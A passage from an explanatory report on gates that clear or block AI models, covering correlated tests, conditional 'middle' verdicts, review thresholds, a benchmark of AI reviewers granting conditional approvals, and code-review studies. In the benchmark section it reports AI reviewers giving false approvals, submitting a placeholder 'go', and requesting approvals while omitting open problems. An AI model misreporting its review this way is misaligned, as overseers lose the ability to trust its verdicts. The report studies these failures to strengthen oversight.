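In the five-test example, *q*/*σ* is 0.0041 and *Ω* is 10, so precision is 96%. A precision of at least *τ* requires *q*/*σ* to be no more than (1 − *τ*)/(*τΩ*). With 100 flawed candidates per good one and a target of 99%, the gate must clear flawed models at no more than about one ten-thousandth of the rate at which it clears good ones.

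To represent tests that err together, Pollanen gives each model a hidden score on each test:

*S* = √*ρ* × *θ* + √(1 − *ρ*) × *ε*.

The model passes a test when *S* is above a threshold. Good and flawed models have different thresholds, set to give each kind the right pass rate on a single test. The random number *θ* is the same for all of a model's tests, while *ε* is drawn afresh for each test. In a flawed model, a high *θ* means that every test in the set is more likely to miss the flaw. The correlation *ρ* determines how strongly *θ* affects the results. When *ρ* is zero the tests are independent, and as it approaches one they come to give the same result. For a given *θ* the results are independent, so Pollanen calculates the chance of passing the gate at each value of *θ* and averages over all of them.

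Pollanen's main example has 100 flawed models per good one. A flawed model passes each test 30% of the time and a good one 95% of the time. The gate requires a model to pass every test and must reach 99% precision.

| Correlation *ρ* | Tests needed | Good models cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | Just under 10% |

Adding tests makes the cleared models more trustworthy, but each new test also gives a good model another chance to fail. With enough tests, a gate that requires a pass on every one rejects almost every model. If the tests are independent, a team can avoid this by allowing some failures. Requiring at least 15 passes out of 20 then meets the 99% target and clears practically every good model. If the tests have a correlation of 0.3, however, even a perfect score on 20 tests gives a precision of only 86%.

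Correlation between tests reduces the reliability of the middle verdict even more. Suppose a team applied Luong Tuan and Sanyal's percentages to Pollanen's 20 tests, so that 19 or 20 passes meant "approved" and 16 to 18 meant "conditional". Pollanen's figures imply that more than 99% of the conditional models would be good if the tests were independent. At a correlation of 0.3, only about 7% would be, although the label and test scores would be the same. The conditional group would then contain about two good models and 25 flawed ones for every ten good models and 1,000 flawed ones tested.

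The extra tests in the five-test example would also help less if they resembled the first five, because similar tests mostly detect and miss the same problems. A person who receives an inconclusive result should therefore look for a different kind of evidence, such as a trial with real users or an examination by an outside expert.

Few teams know how correlated their tests are. Pollanen imagines a team with 500 candidate models, 10 of them good, that releases only those that pass all 12 of its tests. If the correlation is 0.2, as the team assumes, the precision (the share of released models that are good) is 94%. If it is 0.4, the precision falls to 62% and the expected number of flawed models released rises from 0.4 to 4.3. To measure the correlation, a team needs candidates already identified as good or flawed by other means. Directly proving that a gate meets a 99% target takes far more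 of them, about 221,000 flawed candidates in one of Pollanen's calculations, so most teams will have to make a weaker claim.

All these figures come from a mathematical model with assumed error rates, and Pollanen doesn't measure any working gate. The calculations also cover only tests that are imperfect measures of the same underlying quality. Pollanen writes that if each test checks a separate mandatory requirement, a rule that allows some failures doesn't justify waiving a requirement. The bank's sanctions check belongs in a separate pass-or-fail list, regardless of the other scores.

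### How the middle verdicts performed

Luong Tuan and Sanyal have not yet tested their verdicts. Their pilot compared ways of writing test scenarios, and the method they favour covered an average of 48% of a list of 125 regulatory requirements, below the 95% minimum they want for a certificate. A system could therefore have passed 95% of the pilot's scenarios without being tested on about half of the requirements.

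To test the bands, Bousetouane scored 12 combinations of AI model, instructions and field of work on one set of tests, then gave each a final exam made up of different tests. All six blocked combinations failed the exam, all three "ready" ones passed, and two of the three rated "ready with caveats" failed. Three cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they don't suggest that "ready with caveats" means nearly ready.

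One of those two failures shows a weakness in the scoring. A healthcare agent built on a weak model scored 52 for behaviour and above 90 in the other three areas. Its overall score was 80, only about two points below an ordinary average, and no hard block applied. The index was supposed to prevent good documentation from making up for bad behaviour, but it didn't in this case. Bousetouane takes the case as support for requiring a minimum level of capability in high-risk uses. The trial can't show whether the cap works, because all six blocked combinations scored below 57 even without it.

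Maiorano's gate never used its middle verdict. In 38 runs over four weeks, it promoted the chatbot 36 times and rejected it twice, both times because the chatbot cited sources in only half of the cases that needed them. The targets were well below the chatbot's normal performance. For instance, it had to succeed at only 80% of tasks, and before the study it usually succeeded at 92% to 95%. A version therefore either passed easily or had a serious fault. A rarely used middle verdict does little harm, but these runs don't show what engineers would do with one.

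Zeloni and colleagues ran simulations with the stricter setting to see which versions end up in manual review. They compared versions that were five percentage points worse than the old one, unchanged, or five points better.

| Test cases | Worse versions sent to review | Unchanged versions sent to review | Better versions sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 47% | 38% | 24% |
| 200 | 42% | 21% | Under 1% |

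If the three kinds of version were equally common, about two-thirds of the versions sent for review would be worse ones when the gate used 200 test cases, but only 43% when it used 20. With a small test set, the reviewer therefore learns little from a version being sent for review.

Sending more versions to review catches more bad ones but creates more work. When review began at a 50% probability that a version was worse, the gate promoted 30% to 44% of the worse versions, depending on the number of test cases. Lowering the threshold to 40% reduced this to 22% to 35%, but the share of unchanged versions sent to review or blocked rose from 17–39% to 24–49%. Review protects only if reviewers can tell good versions from bad, which the simulation does not test. Reviewers who mostly see false alarms may start approving everything.

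### AI reviewers that grant conditional approval

These gates use a formula to produce the verdict. In *The Last Human Gate*, Canale (2026) tested whether AI models could review projects themselves and grant conditional approvals. The test, DGF-Bench, has 300 synthetic business projects, such as buying software or building an application. Each project goes through five or six reviews on subjects such as security, contracts and operational readiness, and a final review combines the results.

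The reviewer chooses among five verdicts. "Go" means the project can proceed, and "go with reservations" means it can proceed with conditions. "Rework" means the proposal needs changes, "suspension" means something else must happen first, and "no go" means the project is rejected as submitted. The list separates conditional approval from the reasons for waiting, which a single middle verdict would combine.

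A review counts as a full success only if it has the right verdict, the right list of problems and actions, exact quotations from the evidence, and proper authority for any approval.

| Result | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek v4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 100% | 98% | 95% |
| Fully successful review | 95% | 83% | 74% |
| Every review of a project fully successful | 77% | 42% | 25% |
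| Requests for conditional approval | 864 | 394 | 216 |
| Requests rejected | 466 (54%) | 40 (10%) | 14 (6%) |
| Conditional approvals used | 398 | 353 | 202 |

The models nearly always reached the right verdict. Most of their failures were in the quotations, and some were trivial, such as giving two correct values in the wrong order. They gave two false approvals in more than 5,000 reviews. GPT-5.6 Luna approved a contract review although a required data-protection agreement was missing. DeepSeek's model submitted a placeholder "go" for a project it should have refused, after the system forced it to finish. Counting an unfinished review as no approval would easily prevent the second error.

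Before a model's conditional approval could take effect, a separate program checked that the model had listed every open problem, that the rules allowed someone to accept each one, and that the model had authority for that review. The program rejected more than half of Gemini's requests. In one project, Gemini first left out an open problem, then included one that nobody was allowed to accept, and finally gave the correct verdict, "rework". Gemini had the most rejected requests but also the best final results, and it used a conditional approval in all 398 reviews where one was available. The final verdicts alone don't show how often it requested an improper approval. The rejected requests are a good reason to keep the power to approve outside the reviewing model.

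DGF-Bench also keeps a condition open after approval. In a fictional project called Falcon, Gemini found that the runbook (the operating instructions for staff) was still a draft. It obtained a conditional approval that required someone to approve the runbook before the system went live. The program recorded the conditional approval but left the problem open, and Gemini listed both the problem and the remaining work in its verdict of "go with reservations".

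The last review of Falcon nevertheless returned a plain "go", which the benchmark counted as correct. The condition was still in the record, but someone who saw only the final verdict would not have known that the runbook was unfinished. Canale recommends that each review carry forward the open condition, its owner and its status, and that nobody treat an approval as proof that the condition has been met. A stricter rule would forbid a plain "go" in the final review while any earlier condition is still open.

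The benchmark can't show whether conditional approval works in a real company. It checks only that a condition contains some text, so "sort this out later" would count as much as a test with a date. Nobody carries out the required work, so there is no record of whether conditions were met. The same rules were used to generate the projects, guide the reviewers and mark the answers. An ordinary program that applied those rules to the prepared facts got all 1,700 reviews right, which suggests that the benchmark left out much of the difficulty of real reviewing, such as finding the facts and interpreting vague policies. Canale did not test human reviewers for comparison.

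### Approved code changes with comments

Programmers give a kind of conditional approval every day. When a developer submits a change to shared code as a "pull request", a colleague can approve it while leaving comments such as "please add a test for this", and the developer can often merge the change immediately. If developers usually act on such comments, informal conditions may work better than the large cases suggest. Four studies of code review provide indirect evidence, because they examine comments in general rather than specifically those attached to an approval.

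*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of replies to AI reviewers' comments, has a category for developers who say they will handle a suggestion in a later pull request. This is a small post-release obligation, but the reply alone doesn't show whether the developer later made the change.

Labels can also mislead. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) examined 1,408 comments that a review program left on merged changes. A policy required developers to mark how they had dealt with each comment. The study warns that developers may choose "Resolved" for suggestions they did not carry out, which the policy requires them to mark "Closed" or "Won't Fix". Counting resolved comments as repairs, like counting every closed F-35 variance as a fixed fault, would then overestimate how many conditions developers had met.

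Counting code changes can also understate the effect of AI review comments. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) examined replies to AI comments that developers had not acted on and found that 14% of these replies showed that the comment had started a technical debate, which might lead to a change later.

Unclear comments also cause delay. In *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026), problems with communication and the review process made up 47% of the causes of stalling found in comments on specific lines of code. The study recommends that a reviewer state what should change, why, how the author can confirm that the work is done, and whether the comment is blocking or optional. Labeling comments as blocking or optional is close to FDA's practice of listing binding conditions separately from advice, and it would take a reviewer one extra sentence.

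Developers probably act less often on comments that come with an approval, because they no longer need the reviewer's agreement to merge. A team could test this with its own records by finding approvals that asked for a specific change and checking whether the code included it a month later.
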